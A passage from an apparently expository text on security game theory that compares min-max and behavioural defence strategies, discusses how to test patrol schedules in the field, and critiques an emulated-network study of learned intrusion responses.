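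The players also had little chance to learn, because they saw no results between games. Learning may matter a great deal. Moisan and Gonzalez (2017), in *Security under Uncertainty*, found that human defenders have more trouble against attackers who adapt than against attackers who choose at random. They add that little is known about how well game-theoretic defences work against people.

A defender can use a behavioural forecast and still limit the damage from an attacker who ignores it. If the team splits its time equally between the bridge and the refinery, the average damage under the forecast is 34 and the worst case is 50. In this example, lowering the average by one point raises the worst case by about 4.5. That trade is reasonable for daily offences that do limited harm, but poor for a rare attack that could be catastrophic.

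A min-max model should no longer be used if average damage exceeds the calculated limit by more than chance can explain. The limit holds for every attacker in the model, so this would mean that the damage figures or the attack set are wrong, or that the draw was not secret. Doing worse on average than a behavioural strategy is not a reason to discard the model, because it is not designed to give the best average. A behavioural model should be dropped or refitted when attackers start choosing the targets that its strategy protects least.

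### Patrol schedules in the field

The survey by Sinha and colleagues lists many schedules that security agencies have used or tested. Besides the airport, air marshal and Coast Guard systems, they include patrols against poachers in Uganda and Malaysia, ticket inspections on the Los Angeles Metro and traffic enforcement in Israel. The survey shows that agencies find the schedules practical, but it gives no figures for the attacks or crimes they prevented, so readers can't tell from it how much the schedules improve security.

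Terrorist attacks may be too rare for an agency to measure whether patrols reduce them. If an airport would normally suffer an average of one attack every 20 years, there is about a 60% chance of seeing none in ten years even if the patrols have no effect. Poaching, fare evasion and speeding are common enough to measure, so an agency could randomly assign weeks to the new or old patrol schedule and compare the number of offences.

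The comparison needs a measure that doesn't depend on where the patrols go. Rangers who visit an area more often will find more snares there, even if poachers are setting fewer. Counting snares only at a fixed sample of locations, which rangers search equally often under both schedules, would avoid this bias. If a fair trial of reasonable length shows no improvement, the agency has no good reason to keep paying for the new schedule.

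### Emulated networks

Testing a response system on a company's live network is risky because a wrong response can shut out customers. Researchers can instead build an *emulation*, a copy of the network that runs real software on separate computers. An emulation is more realistic than a simulation, which only draws events from probability distributions.

In *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers*, Hammar and Stadler emulate a network of 31 devices with artificial clients. They treat intrusion response as an *optimal stopping* problem, in which the main decision is when to act. The defender has seven responses in a fixed order, from revoking user certificates to blocking all incoming traffic, and decides when to use the next one. The attacker decides when to start and stop the attack.

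The study has three steps:

1. Hammar and Stadler ran the emulated network for 23,000 time steps of 30 seconds each, or about eight days, and recorded the number of alerts with and without an intrusion.
2. They used these records to build a fast simulation, in which the attacker and the defender repeatedly learned to respond to each other.
3. They tested the learned strategies in the emulated network against simpler rules. One rule acted on any alert, and another acted whenever Snort, a widely used intrusion detection program, had dropped 100 packets of data.

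The learned defence did almost as well in the emulation as in the simulation. Intrusions lasted two time steps on average under the learned defence, compared with three under the Snort rule. It also blocked more of the attacker's traffic, but slightly more client traffic too. The rule that acted on any alert kept intrusions close to zero, but only by blocking nearly everyone before an attack began. As the attacker learned, both simple rules got worse while the learned defence improved.

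This is better evidence than a simulation alone, because the responses were real commands and the alerts came from real software. For safety reasons, Hammar and Stadler didn't try the defence on the live network, but they are confident it would work there because the simulation and emulation matched closely.

The match mainly shows that the simulation reproduces the emulation that supplied its data. The test attacker chose when to intrude, but his commands came at random from a fixed list of scans, password-guessing attacks and known exploits. The same list had produced the alert records used to train the defender. Those records could be misleading if an attacker used tools that trigger fewer alerts.

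Suppose the defender thinks there is a 10% chance that a machine is compromised, and in his records intrusions trigger an alert 80% of the time and normal traffic 5% of the time. If no alert appears, Bayes' rule lowers his estimate to 2.3%. But if the intruder has a new tool that triggers no more alerts than normal traffic, the estimate should stay at 10%. If the defender keeps using the old alert rates, each step without an alert makes him more confident that the machine is safe and less likely to respond.

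A stricter test would reserve some attack tools for the final trial, leaving them out of the training data, or use hired testers who choose their own. Recordings of normal traffic from the real network would also help, because artificial clients may trigger fewer false alarms than a company's staff. If the learned defence then does worse than the simple Snort rule, the company shouldn't let it act without a person's approval.
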